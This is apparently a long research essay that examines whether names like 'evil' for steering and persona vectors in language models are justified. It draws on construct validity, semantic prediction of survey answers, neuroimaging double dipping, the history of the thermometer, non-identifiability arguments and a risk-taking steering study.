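The Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund made the more radical claim that some findings in psychology could not have come out otherwise, because they follow from what the words mean. An example would be a study showing that people are surprised by events they didn't expect. *What is psychologic?*, which outlines a system of definitions and axioms for common-sense psychology, calls such work "pseudo-empirical". Such a study can still test the procedure, since failing to find the necessary result would mean that something had gone wrong.

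The charge of circularity applies to only part of the steering test. Whether adding a vector changes a model's text is a causal question that no definition can settle. The circular part is the evaluation dependency. If the researcher built the vector from instructions to hurt and manipulate people, and the judge's rubric defines evil as hurting and manipulating people, then a resulting change in the text counts as "evil" in large part because of the shared definition.

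*Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) measured how much of the pattern in workplace survey answers a computer could predict from the wording of the questions alone. Someone who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably agree with "I do not want to quit this job", so explaining a correlation between the two doesn't require a theory of motivation. The researchers used two kinds of algorithm to score how similar in meaning each pair of questions was. One kind learns from the contexts in which words appear, and can detect that "doctors operate on patients" is close to "physicians do surgery". The other looks words up in a lexical database. The researchers then used the scores to predict how strongly people's answers to each pair correlated.

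| Survey | Respondents | Variance explained by wording | With scale membership added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership, at a financial company | 1,649 | 79% | 86% |
| Leadership, motivation and outcomes, at a research agency | 255 | 53% | 68% |
| Leadership, commitment and outcomes, in the armed forces | 981 | 47% | 87% |
| Five-factor personality test, at a business school | 5,332 | 0.4% | not reported |

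Arnulf and colleagues summarize the workplace results as 60–86%. They computed the similarities in English, but the respondents answered in Norwegian, so the result doesn't depend on the sound or spelling of particular words.

The figures for wording alone are the ones to rely on. When the researchers added which scales the questions came from, the predicted average correlations between scales matched the observed ones exactly, as they would in any regression that fits a separate average to each pair of scales, whatever the questions mean. The algorithms also couldn't tell "It is raining" from "It is not raining", so for the leadership questionnaire the researchers used theory to decide which correlations should be negative, and some of the predictive success came from that.

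The personality test is an important exception. Wording explained almost nothing, yet the expected five factors showed up clearly in the answers. Arnulf and colleagues had predicted this, because developers of such tests try to choose questions that don't just repeat each other. The result could also reflect the limits of the algorithms. In *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025) recall that in 1965 D'Andrade predicted the results of factor analyses almost perfectly from ratings of word similarity. They note that his items were relatively abstract and suggest repeating the work with more concrete ones.

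A follow-up, *Culture Blind Leadership Research*, points out that overlap in meaning within a scale is intentional, because it makes the questions consistent, but overlap between scales is contamination. In the persona-vector recipe, the overlap is between the test and what it tests. This is again the evaluation dependency, and to a small extent the naming dependency, because wording can produce a pattern that seems to come from behavior.

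Arnulf and colleagues propose replacing the usual null hypothesis, that two questions are unrelated, with the correlation their wording predicts. The same approach suits language model directions well. If steering toward "evil" raises scores for "cruel", a researcher should compare the rise with the one expected from the two words' overlap in meaning. This is a much stricter test than comparing it with the effect of a random vector.

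### Construct validity and its limits

Psychologists already had a general account of how to justify a test's name. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced *construct validity* for attributes, such as anxiety, that no single observation defines. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave as the theory of the attribute predicts. Anxiety scores should rise before an exam, for example, and fall after a sedative. Linked predictions like these form what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network. A failed prediction counts against the test, the theory or both, and the test's name gains support as more predictions are confirmed.

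Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this into a concrete check in 1959. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations. Let $r(t_a, u_b)$ be the correlation between trait $t$ measured by method $a$ and trait $u$ measured by method $b$. *Convergent validity* requires different methods to agree about the same trait, so $r(t_a, t_b)$ should be well above zero. *Discriminant validity* requires this agreement to be stronger than the correlations between different traits:

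$$r(t_a, t_b) > r(t_a, u_b) \quad \text{and} \quad r(t_a, t_b) > r(t_a, u_a)$$

The comparison with $r(t_a, u_a)$ is included because a shared method can make different traits look related. In a meta-analysis of 45 samples that Leising and colleagues discuss, ratings of different traits correlated at 0.16 on average when the same person gave both, and at 0.03 to 0.04 when different people did. Most of the apparent relation between traits therefore came from using the same rater. Using the same judge or prompt format can have the same effect in language model experiments.

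It would be natural to conclude that a second judge solves the problem, but Leising and colleagues explain why it doesn't remove overlap in meaning. Their example is "punctual" and "reliable", which both depend on how late a person tends to be. If lateness is the only thing the two judgments share, the correlation between them is the product of how strongly each one reflects it:

$$\rho = \beta_{\text{punctual}} \times \beta_{\text{reliable}}$$

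If the strengths are 0.8 and 0.6, for example, the correlation is 0.48. It stays at 0.48 if one person judges punctuality and another judges reliability a year later, because both are still describing the same late arrivals. Using a new rater removes the effect of one rater's habits, and rating later removes the effect of passing moods, but neither changes what the words refer to. Adding a second LLM judge with the same rubric doesn't change that either.

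One remedy that does address the vocabulary problem is to record behavior directly, without a human rater, as some psychologists have done with economic games and smartphone use. Another is to separate what a word describes from whether it is praise or blame. "Overbearing" and "submissive" are near opposites, but both are unflattering. When researchers had people describe themselves with sets of words balanced in this way, the most general factor grouped the flattering words together, including ones that contradicted each other. This seems especially relevant to "evil" because it is such an unflattering word. A vector built from it may partly represent badness in general, and a judge may give it a high score for that reason.

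### Selecting and testing with the same data

Brain imaging has a form of circularity that doesn't depend on language. A scan typically divides the brain into about 100,000 small cubes, called voxels, and researchers often select the ones that respond in the expected way before analyzing them further. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned against "double dipping", or using the same data for the selection and the analysis. Every measurement contains some noise, and a voxel whose noise happens to favor the hypothesis is more likely to be selected. When the data are reused, the same noise looks like evidence.

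Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked 134 papers that used functional MRI brain scans, all published in five prestigious journals in 2008. At least 57 contained a circular analysis, although the researchers didn't think this made all of those papers' main claims wrong.

Their demonstration used a real experiment in which people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels using all the scanning runs before splitting the data, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgment task with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When they replaced the brain data with random numbers, the accuracy was about the same.

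They then selected the voxels using data independent of the test. Accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance, as it should. The two results on the real data had looked equally reliable, but accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant.

Selecting voxels with a strict statistical test doesn't prevent the problem. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active under conditions A and B, then selected voxels that responded more to A than to an inactive condition. A standard test on those voxels found a significant difference between A and B in 20 of 100 runs, instead of the roughly 5 expected by chance.

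The same thing can happen with a difference in means. Suppose we have $n = 200$ responses on each side, and their activations are lists of $d = 4{,}096$ numbers that are pure, independent noise. Each response helped to form the average for its own side, so its projection leans toward that side. Measured in standard deviations of the projections within a side, the gap between the two sides is about

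$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 4096}{200}} \approx 6.4$$

A plot would show two cleanly separated groups even though there is no real difference between them. For new responses, the expected gap between the groups is zero. The effect is smaller in real activations because their entries are correlated, but projecting the responses that produced a vector is still poor evidence that the vector would separate new ones.

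Double dipping in brain imaging corresponds to the selection dependency, and the same remedy applies. A researcher can build the vector from one set of questions, choose the layer using a second and run the final test on a third. Feng and colleagues used the same held-out questions to choose the layer and run the final test, so they would have needed only one more set. The final test must also use responses that the judge hasn't filtered, because filtering would reintroduce the selection dependency.

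Fresh data doesn't remove the circularity caused by a shared vocabulary, just as more samples didn't help in the toy example. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* distinguishes circular analyses of noise, which independent data can fix, from circular analyses of knowledge, which recover what researchers already knew. It contrasts speculative models with a benchmark model that captures existing knowledge. For a trait vector, existing knowledge includes what "evil" means, so the benchmark would be much like the one Arnulf and colleagues propose.

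### How the thermometer came to overrule the hand

Neither fresh data nor a benchmark resolves the dependency on the category. The history of the thermometer suggests that starting from an everyday category is fine as long as one can correct it later. In *Inventing Temperature*, Chang (2004) asks how scientists came to judge the accuracy of thermometers without relying on the thermometers themselves. They risked circular reasoning because checking that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter requires knowing the temperature at each point, which requires a thermometer.

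People first judged temperature by touch. Early thermometers agreed with touch in obvious cases, such as boiling water and snow, which gave people some reason to trust them where touch was unreliable. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water. A thermometer gives the same reading in both cases, so it made sense to conclude that touch was wrong.

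The nineteenth-century French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to choose between types of thermometer without assuming that any of them was correct. He tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the kind of glass. Air thermometers were the most consistent. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that Chang doesn't think this finally escapes circularity, because Regnault could always have varied something else and at some point had to judge that the agreement was good enough. Chang calls the wider process *epistemic iteration*, in which scientists accept an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

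Regnault's test would be easy to adapt. A researcher could extract an "evil" vector several times, using different prompt writers, tones and topics, and check whether the vectors rank the same new texts in the same order. Feng and colleagues did part of this when they compared four prompt writers, but they compared only steering scores. Disagreement between the vectors would be strong evidence against the label, but agreement would be weaker evidence for it, because if every writer makes villains theatrical, the vectors will agree even though they mostly represent melodrama.

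Thermometers were consistent, and temperature also appeared in laws about gases, melting and boiling. Those laws gave scientists independent reasons to trust the instrument over the hand. Cronbach and Meehl called such a system of laws a nomological network. Gänger (2025) recounts in *38°C* that by 1870 the Brazilian physician João Vicente Torres Homem was telling readers that feeling a patient's skin was no longer enough, because a physician could easily be mistaken.

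In the studies described so far, everyday judgment still takes precedence over the trait vector. When Geng and colleagues' projections contradicted the human ratings of some characters, the natural conclusion was that the projections were wrong. An "evil" vector could correct our use of the word only if it predicted something about a model's conduct that people get wrong when they judge by the everyday word.

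## What successful steering shows about a label

In a steering test, researchers add a direction to a model's activations and a judge scores the answers for a trait such as "evil". If the score rises far more than it does with random vectors of the same length, then adding the direction is *sufficient* to raise the score in that model, at that layer and strength. People who defend the label usually point to this test because, once the answers turn evil, it no longer seems to matter where the word came from.

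A steering vector may be sufficient to produce a behavior only on average. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the results varied widely, and individual samples often moved the opposite way. A vector that is sufficient to produce bad behavior also need not be what the model relies on when it behaves badly without steering.

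### Which part of the vector does the work

Let $g$ list how many points the judge's score $S$ gains for a small push along each coordinate of the activation. To a first approximation, steering with $v$ changes the score by

$$\Delta S \approx \alpha\, g \cdot v$$

In the toy example, $v = (1, 2)$, so at $\alpha = 1$ the score changes by $g_{\text{malice}} + 2\,g_{\text{melodrama}}$. Suppose it rises by 30 points. The test measures only this total, which could come entirely from malice, entirely from melodrama at 15 points per unit, or from both at 10 points per unit each.

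This ambiguity can affect real results. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, punctuation habits, personas such as pirates and famous scientists, and faults such as sycophancy, and used GPT-4.1 to score the results. One of the most steerable behaviors was hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact. Steering raised its score over 60 points higher than prompting did. Bas and Novak suggest that such failings have distinct representations that are easy to amplify.

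But steering also damaged the text. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and relevance to the question fell to 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. A model whose answers drift from the question will probably also produce more false statements, whichever direction is used to steer it. So part of the hallucination result could come from general damage. To check, one could steer with random vectors strong enough to reduce coherence by the same amount, which is a fairer control than random vectors of the same length as the original steering vector.

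Bas and Novak also warn that their judge may have scored exaggerated answers higher than subtle ones. If so, melodrama could raise a trait score in practice much as it does in the toy example.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath make a more general objection, that steering can't single out one direction as the cause of a behavior because infinitely many vectors would have the same effect. Their argument is about logits, the numbers a model computes for every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. For a prompt $x$, let $J(x)$ be the matrix that gives the change in each logit for a small change in each coordinate of the activation. If $o$ is the list of logits, then for small $\alpha$

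$$o(x, \alpha v) \approx o(x, 0) + \alpha\, J(x)\, v$$

Now suppose that some vector $v_0$, pointing in a different direction from $v$, has no effect on the logits, so that $J(x)\,v_0 = 0$. Such vectors make up the *null space* of $J(x)$. Adding $v_0$ to the steering vector gives

$$J(x)(v + v_0) = J(x)v + J(x)v_0 = J(x)v$$

The vector $v + \beta v_0$ therefore has the same first-order effect as $v$ for any number $\beta$. This gives infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions, and we can't tell from the output which of them we added. Venkatesh and Kurapath call this *non-identifiability*.

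The algebra is right, but whether it applies depends on the model. The matrix has a row for each token in the vocabulary (well over 100,000 in both of their models) and a column for each coordinate (4,096 in one model and 2,048 in the other). A matrix with far more rows than columns needn't have any null space beyond the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite earlier work suggesting that many directions have almost no effect in large networks, which would give approximate equivalence. The matrix also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may have one on another.

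Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space by measuring how activations varied across 200 prompts. Depending on the layer, they found appreciable variation along only 57 to 63 directions in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B. But 200 activations, one per prompt, can vary along at most 199 directions around their average, so most of the space would have shown no variation whatever the model was like. A direction along which activations rarely vary can also have a large effect when someone pushes activations along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions with little variation are the ones with no effect on the logits.

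### How well the experiments support non-identifiability

Their experiments covered formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in both models. For each trait they built a difference-in-means vector from 50 pairs of prompts, then used existing text classifiers to score the steered output. They compared vectors using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible.

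| What they compared with steering by $v$ | Size of the difference (Cohen's $d$) |
|---|---|
| $v$ plus a random perpendicular vector, ten tries per trait | About 0.12 on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen |
| $v$ plus each of 50 random perpendicular vectors | Averages of 0.08 to 0.29, depending on trait and model |
| A vector for the same trait from a different extraction method | Below 0.27 in all ten cases |
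| $v$ plus a perpendicular vector, on familiar and new kinds of prompt | Mostly small, but about 0.7 for two traits on familiar prompts |

These small differences could arise without a null space. The random vectors in the first two rows had length 1, but Venkatesh and Kurapath did not scale $v$ to a fixed length or report its length. If $v$ had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by less than six degrees, and the cosine between $v$ and the sum would be 0.995. We would then expect nearly the same output. Also, a vector perpendicular to $v$ is not necessarily in the null space, which depends on $J$.

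In a further test in their appendix, they scaled the perpendicular vectors to the same length as $v$ and measured the change in the logits directly. A vector in the null space would have changed the logits by about zero, but the perpendicular vectors changed them by 54% to 105% as much as $v$ did.

Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret this test differently, because adding the perpendicular vector to $v$ moved the logits less than replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. The ratio between the two changes was 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing $v$ removes one effect and introduces another, while adding a vector only introduces one. If $v$ moves the logits by $a$, a random vector moves them by $b$, and the two effects are roughly perpendicular, the expected ratio is

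$$R \approx \frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

For formality in Llama, $a$ was 119 and $b$ was 64, which gives a ratio of about 0.48, close to the reported 0.47. We'd therefore expect a ratio below 1 even if the perpendicular vectors are far from the null space.

The comparison of extraction methods seems more impressive. The second method used the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosine between this component and the difference-in-means vector ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, but the outputs differed by only 0.19.

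However, two vectors that both do nothing would also produce matching outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shift behavior, but they give no effect size comparing a steered model with an unsteered one. There is also some reason to suspect that the effects were small. A principal component has no natural sign, because the calculation finds a line and either direction along it is equally valid. If these components had strong effects on the traits, some should have pushed the opposite way from the difference-in-means vector and produced a large gap. All ten would point the right way by chance only 1 time in 1,024. Unless the researchers chose the signs by looking at the effects, the simplest explanation is that neither vector changed the scores much.

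Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the differences of about 0.7, for truthfulness and agreeableness, to classifiers giving more variable scores for these traits. But Cohen's $d$ divides by the standard deviation, so more variable scores should usually make $d$ smaller.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) provides better evidence that different vectors can have similar effects. Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. For the same behavior, seven types of prompt produced vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. The vectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors. This makes it hard to call any one of them *the* direction for a behavior, although it doesn't show that their differences lie in a null space.

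### Why a null space does not make names interchangeable

Suppose Venkatesh and Kurapath are right and the null space is large. Any steering vector then splits into two perpendicular parts, one in the null space and one outside it:

$$v = v_{\text{eff}} + v_{\text{null}}, \qquad Jv = Jv_{\text{eff}}$$

If two vectors have the same first-order effect, their difference lies in the null space, so they have the same effective part $v_{\text{eff}}$. Similarly, people can push a railway wagon from different angles and move it equally. We can't work out the angle of a push by watching the wagon, but the force along the track is the same in every case.

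The dispute over the name is about $v_{\text{eff}}$, the effective part of the steering vector, because it determines whether steering makes the model malicious or theatrical. Adding a null-space component leaves $v_{\text{eff}}$ fixed, so the existence of infinitely many vectors with the same effect doesn't make "evil" and "theatrical" equally good names. A unique steering vector could also be misnamed: in a model with no null space, the toy researcher could still have called a mostly melodramatic vector "evil".

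Non-identifiability matters more when someone uses the vector to monitor a model. Suppose the toy model has a third coordinate for answer length, which the later layers ignore. If the evil answers happened to be longer, the extracted vector might be $(1, 2, 5)$ instead of $(1, 2, 0)$. The two vectors steer identically, but as a detector, $(1, 2, 5)$ would give a malicious answer at $(1, 0, 0)$ a projection of 0.18 and a harmless but long answer at $(0, 0, 1)$ a projection of 0.91. No steering test could reveal this problem, because the third coordinate has no effect on the output.

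Null spaces also can't account for every set of vectors that work equally well. jacob g w, a researcher who blogged about steering vectors in 2024, found many that produced very similar behavior while all being perpendicular to each other. Suppose each of $n$ such vectors raises a score by the same amount $c$. If the model responded linearly, their average would raise it by $c$ too:

$$g \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g \cdot v_i = c$$

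*The result of averaging the first 20 generated orthogonal vectors*, a discussion of vectors that made a model write code, reports that averaging them mostly produced refusals. Averages of only a few vectors came closest to working. One suggested explanation is that the averages were too short. The average of 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length has about 22% of that length, which would matter if a vector had to pass some threshold to have its effect, but not if the response were linear.

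### One direction, four behaviors

Steering strength is also a problem for naming. If we call a direction "evil", the name should still fit when we add the direction at twice the strength.

Hewitt (2026) built a counterexample in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Under the linear representation hypothesis, directions in activation space correspond to concepts the model uses. Hewitt examines the version from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. In that version, adding the vectors for two features should give both features, and a longer vector should mean a more intense feature or more confidence that it is present.

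Hewitt found the vectors by optimization rather than by averaging activations. The procedure adjusted them step by step to make the desired responses likely, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. In the first experiment, Hewitt found one direction that steered a model toward four different tasks, with only one task appearing at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. In the second experiment, two vectors steered toward different tasks, but their sum steered toward an unrelated third task.

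Hewitt interprets these results as highly nonlinear processing. They cast doubt on labels even if the processing is simpler than that, because what we see in the output depends on which behavior wins. Suppose two vectors change the model's preference for three competing behaviors as follows:

| Behavior | Effect of $v_1$ | Effect of $v_2$ | Effect of $v_1 + v_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −3 | 0 |
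| B | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| C | +2 | +2 | +4 |

Every effect here is additive, yet a researcher would still name $v_1$ after A and $v_2$ after B, then be surprised when adding them produced C. Changing the steering strength can cause the same kind of surprise. If A starts at −1 and gains 2 per unit of steering, while B starts at −4 and gains 4, A is ahead at strength 1 and B is ahead at strength 2. This may not be what happened in Hewitt's experiments, and the explanation works less well for behaviors that could appear together in one answer. But it shows how a label based on the most visible effect at one strength can be wrong at others, even in a fully linear system.

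These results concern vectors made for the purpose, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly. There is no evidence that an ordinary "evil" vector turns into something else at twice the strength. The "nervous" vector from Feng and colleagues raised the nervousness score steadily up to $\alpha = 2$. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and found that trait scores usually peaked at low to moderate values, then fell. Coherence fell throughout, so the later decline in trait scores may just reflect incoherent text. Neither study had raters assess what else the vector did as its strength changed, which would be needed to find a milder version of Hewitt's effect.

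### Whether optimized vectors are natural

Hewitt sees no good reason to call a difference in means more natural than an optimized vector. Someone might call Hewitt's optimized vectors artificial because an optimizer can exploit any quirk of the model, while a difference in means comes from activations that the model produced itself. Hewitt answers that averages of activations in thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that optimized vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

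Hewitt discusses an opposing view from Africa, whose 2026 post "Some intuitions on steering vectors" argues, partly from a sense of naturalness, that difference-in-means steering should be expected to work. Hewitt sees some merit in this intuition but doubts that such steering is necessarily natural, and notes that it performs worse than optimized steering. The performance point seems weaker to me than the demand for a definition, because a vector can be the best tool for changing a behavior without being what the model uses to produce it.

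One candidate definition starts from the averages. At $\alpha = 1$, adding a difference in means to the average activation without the trait gives exactly the average activation with it:

$$\bar{h}^- + v = \bar{h}^+$$

On average, then, steering at this strength takes the model to the middle of a region that it reaches without steering. An optimized vector is not guaranteed to do this. But the middle of a region may be a point the model never reaches. Hewitt mentions earlier work showing that models represent the days of the week as a ring. A straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through the inside of the ring, where there are no days, and the average of all seven days is at the empty center.

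*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) suggests a stricter definition, although it doesn't address Hewitt's challenge. Its method steers along the shape that the activations form, which for weekdays would mean going around the ring. This changed the model's output smoothly from one distribution to another. Straight-line steering can match the average of the target distribution without constraining its spread or shape, which may be why it sometimes produces incoherent text.

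If a natural intervention is one that stays within the region of activations a model actually produces, researchers could check whether Hewitt's vectors leave that region. They could run the same check on persona vectors, which might leave it at high strengths. But this defense creates a problem for the labels. A path around a ring has no single direction, so if evil had a curved representation, "evil" would have to name a region or a path, and "the evil direction" would be at best an approximation.

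### Whether well-separated examples predict steering

Across their 50 behaviors, Bas and Novak found almost no relation between how far apart examples with and without a trait lie along a direction and the trait scores after steering with it. If the direction really represents the trait, we might expect greater separation to go with higher scores. The correlation was −0.045, and separation explained 0.2% of the variation in scores. With only 50 behaviors, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.32 to 0.24, so it rules out a strong relation but not a weak one.

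Braun, by contrast, found that behaviors were easier to steer reliably when the positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction, and when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions.

The two studies probably measured different things. Braun measured how clearly the two groups of activations separate, which depends on their spread as well as the distance between them. Bas and Novak describe their measure as the size of the activation difference, but their list of analyses refers to the difference in *trait scores* between the two sets of examples, which would measure how differently the judge rated them. They also used the final trait score as their outcome, not the rise from an unsteered baseline, so a trait the model already showed could score high even if steering did little.

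If they did use the raw activation difference, noise could have hidden a relation, because random variation makes a difference in means longer, especially with few examples. Bas and Novak found that the raw difference got shorter as they added examples, while steering improved, so length was evidently a poor guide to the vector's quality.

A direction could also separate examples well but steer poorly, or the reverse, for reasons unrelated to measurement. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes that a vector needs one component along an axis specific to each sample and another perpendicular to it. If $\theta$ is the angle between the vector and the axis, the proposed effect per unit of length is proportional to a power of $\cos\theta$ times a power of $\sin\theta$. With positive powers, a vector lying exactly along the axis would have no effect.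 The formula assumes that the two components multiply, but it shows that the direction that best describes a difference need not be the one that best produces it.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested steering on 24 groups of concepts. For each group, the researchers chose one correct answer token, built a difference-in-means vector for it, and measured how much steering raised that token's probability. Steering worked best where the concept already lined up with the part of the model that turns activations into output tokens. This alignment, measured in Gemma, predicted steering success in Qwen-7B and Llama-8B with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. A concept could also be present in a form that difference-in-means steering couldn't use.

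Failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. Success is ambiguous too, because a vector may work by making certain words more likely. These experiments used single-token answers, so the pattern may not hold for long replies. But if an "evil" vector mainly makes villainous words more likely, a judge could score the text high for evil even when its advice is harmless.

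## Separating a disposition from the words that describe it

Researchers can guard against a vector that only makes villainous words more likely by keeping trait vocabulary out of the prompts that produce it. They can also test the vector on a decision that no judge has to interpret, such as how much risk a model takes in a gamble.

### Clues in place of the trait word

*AutoLexSteer* treats unintended differences between positive and negative prompts as a central problem for steering. To address this, it has GPT-4o write clues for each word without naming it. To steer from "treasury" toward "bank", both lists of clues include "money" and "finance" to keep the subject the same, while the "bank" list adds clues like "teller" and the "treasury" list adds clues like "bonds". Filters then discard lists that contain either target word or a variant of it, and pairs whose lengths differ by more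 than two tokens, leaving about 130 of every 500 pairs.

The researchers also used clues to steer Llama-3.1-8B from "sycophantic" to "honest". When users made leading claims, the clue-based vector raised a judge's score for honest answers from 0.39 to 1.54 on a scale from 0 to 2, while a vector built from standard multiple-choice examples raised it to 1.24. The clue-based vector also caused less needless disagreement with reasonable opinions (0.30, compared with 0.62).

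To get this far, however, they had to switch off the filter for near-synonyms, because it removed clues such as "truthful" for "honest". It is hard to hint at honesty without such words. So near-synonyms of "honest" still shaped the vector, even though the prompts left out the word itself.

### Control tasks

Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. A probe may do well because the activations encode the property, or because the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each probe a second task with random answers. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept it fixed, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn this only by memorizing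 words. They then calculated

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity (the gap between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network used as the probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo.

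*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the way to tell whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model, but the control has a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74% on random tags, although other tests suggested it could learn little by itself. The researchers questioned the assumption that activations can't contain the answers to a random task. Activations encode which word the model is reading, and in this control task the word determines the tag.

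Random labels also don't rule out shortcuts. In the toy example, melodrama is present in the activations, so a probe that relied on it would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. Its selectivity would be high even though it had found the wrong trait.

A better control tests for the specific shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's reasoning would let it recover the right answer. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, so position alone can't explain their performance.

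### Four sources for a risk-taking direction

In their risk-taking study, Kocielnik and colleagues apply this kind of control to steering, using games instead of a judge. They built directions in nine ways. Two methods use instructions to take or avoid risk in a particular game, for example by flipping as many cards as possible. Three use descriptions of a risk-taking person that mention neither game, and one of these is the persona-vector variant discussed earlier. Two use Big Five profiles that don't mention risk and describe someone who is, among other things, outgoing, careless and calm.

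The remaining two methods use the model's own choices. In the simpler one, the researchers give the model 32 versions of a card game with different odds and stakes. They rank the versions by how many cards the model would turn over on average, then subtract its mean activation on the lower half from its mean activation on the upper half. This method requires no written description of risk-taking and no judge to decide which examples count.

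They tested the directions in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B, using two games that psychologists developed to measure risk-taking in people. In the Columbia Card Task, 32 cards lie face down and the player knows how many are loss cards. Every other card earns points, but a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. The model has to say in advance how many cards, $k$, it will turn over. The researchers read its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the possible numbers:

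$$\text{score} = \log \frac{P(k > 16)}{P(k \le 16)}$$

The second game is the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. Each pump of a balloon earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player loses the money. The score is the log-odds that the model commits to more than half of the maximum number of pumps.

The models also filled in two questionnaires. One is a 44-item Big Five inventory that never mentions risk. The researchers scored it using the personality profile of people who take more risks. The other, DOSPERT, asks how likely the respondent would be to do each of 30 risky things, such as bungee jumping or betting a day's income on a horse race.

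For each direction, the researchers measured the *swing*, which is the score when they added the direction minus the score when they subtracted it. They did the same with eight random directions per model, at the same layers and strength. A direction "cleared the control" if its swing was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average, on the intended side. The random average is a much better baseline than zero, because some models' scores change a lot whichever direction is added. On the card task, method swings varied ten times as much in Qwen as in Ministral.

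### What each direction changed

The table gives median swings, measured in standard deviations of the random swings. A cell is one method in one model on one game.

| Source of the direction | Swing on games | Game cells that cleared the control | Swing on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 11 of 16 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 16 of 16 | 1.8 |
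| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 0 of 24 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 0 of 16 | 8.9 |

The directions from descriptions and profiles beat the control in 31 of 40 questionnaire cells and in none of the 40 game cells. Steering with them made the models describe themselves as bigger risk-takers but had no reliable effect on how they played the games. Directions from the models' own choices showed the opposite pattern.

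Stronger steering didn't change this. Kocielnik and colleagues tried doses up to eight times the main one for all five description and profile methods except the persona-vector variant, and the average effect on the games never exceeded 1.3. At doses below three times the main one, the only game effects that exceeded the control were in the wrong direction, with Qwen becoming more cautious at cards.

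The researchers gave the models the same descriptions as system prompts to test whether extracting the vectors had lost something the descriptions contained. The prompts typically had about 11 times the effect of the vectors, but they still mostly changed questionnaire answers. *The Personality Illusion* similarly reports that persona prompts shifted self-reports as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on behavior. So for risk-taking, the gap between questionnaire answers and behavior seems to come from how models respond to such descriptions, whether delivered as prompts or as vectors.

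Another objection is that the researchers read the own-choice and task-instruction directions when the model was about to answer in the game, but read most of the descriptions over neutral text. A direction taken at the moment of decision might affect decisions more, whatever its source. The prompting experiment counts against this, since prompting does not depend on where activations are read, but the researchers did not test the descriptions as vectors under the same conditions.

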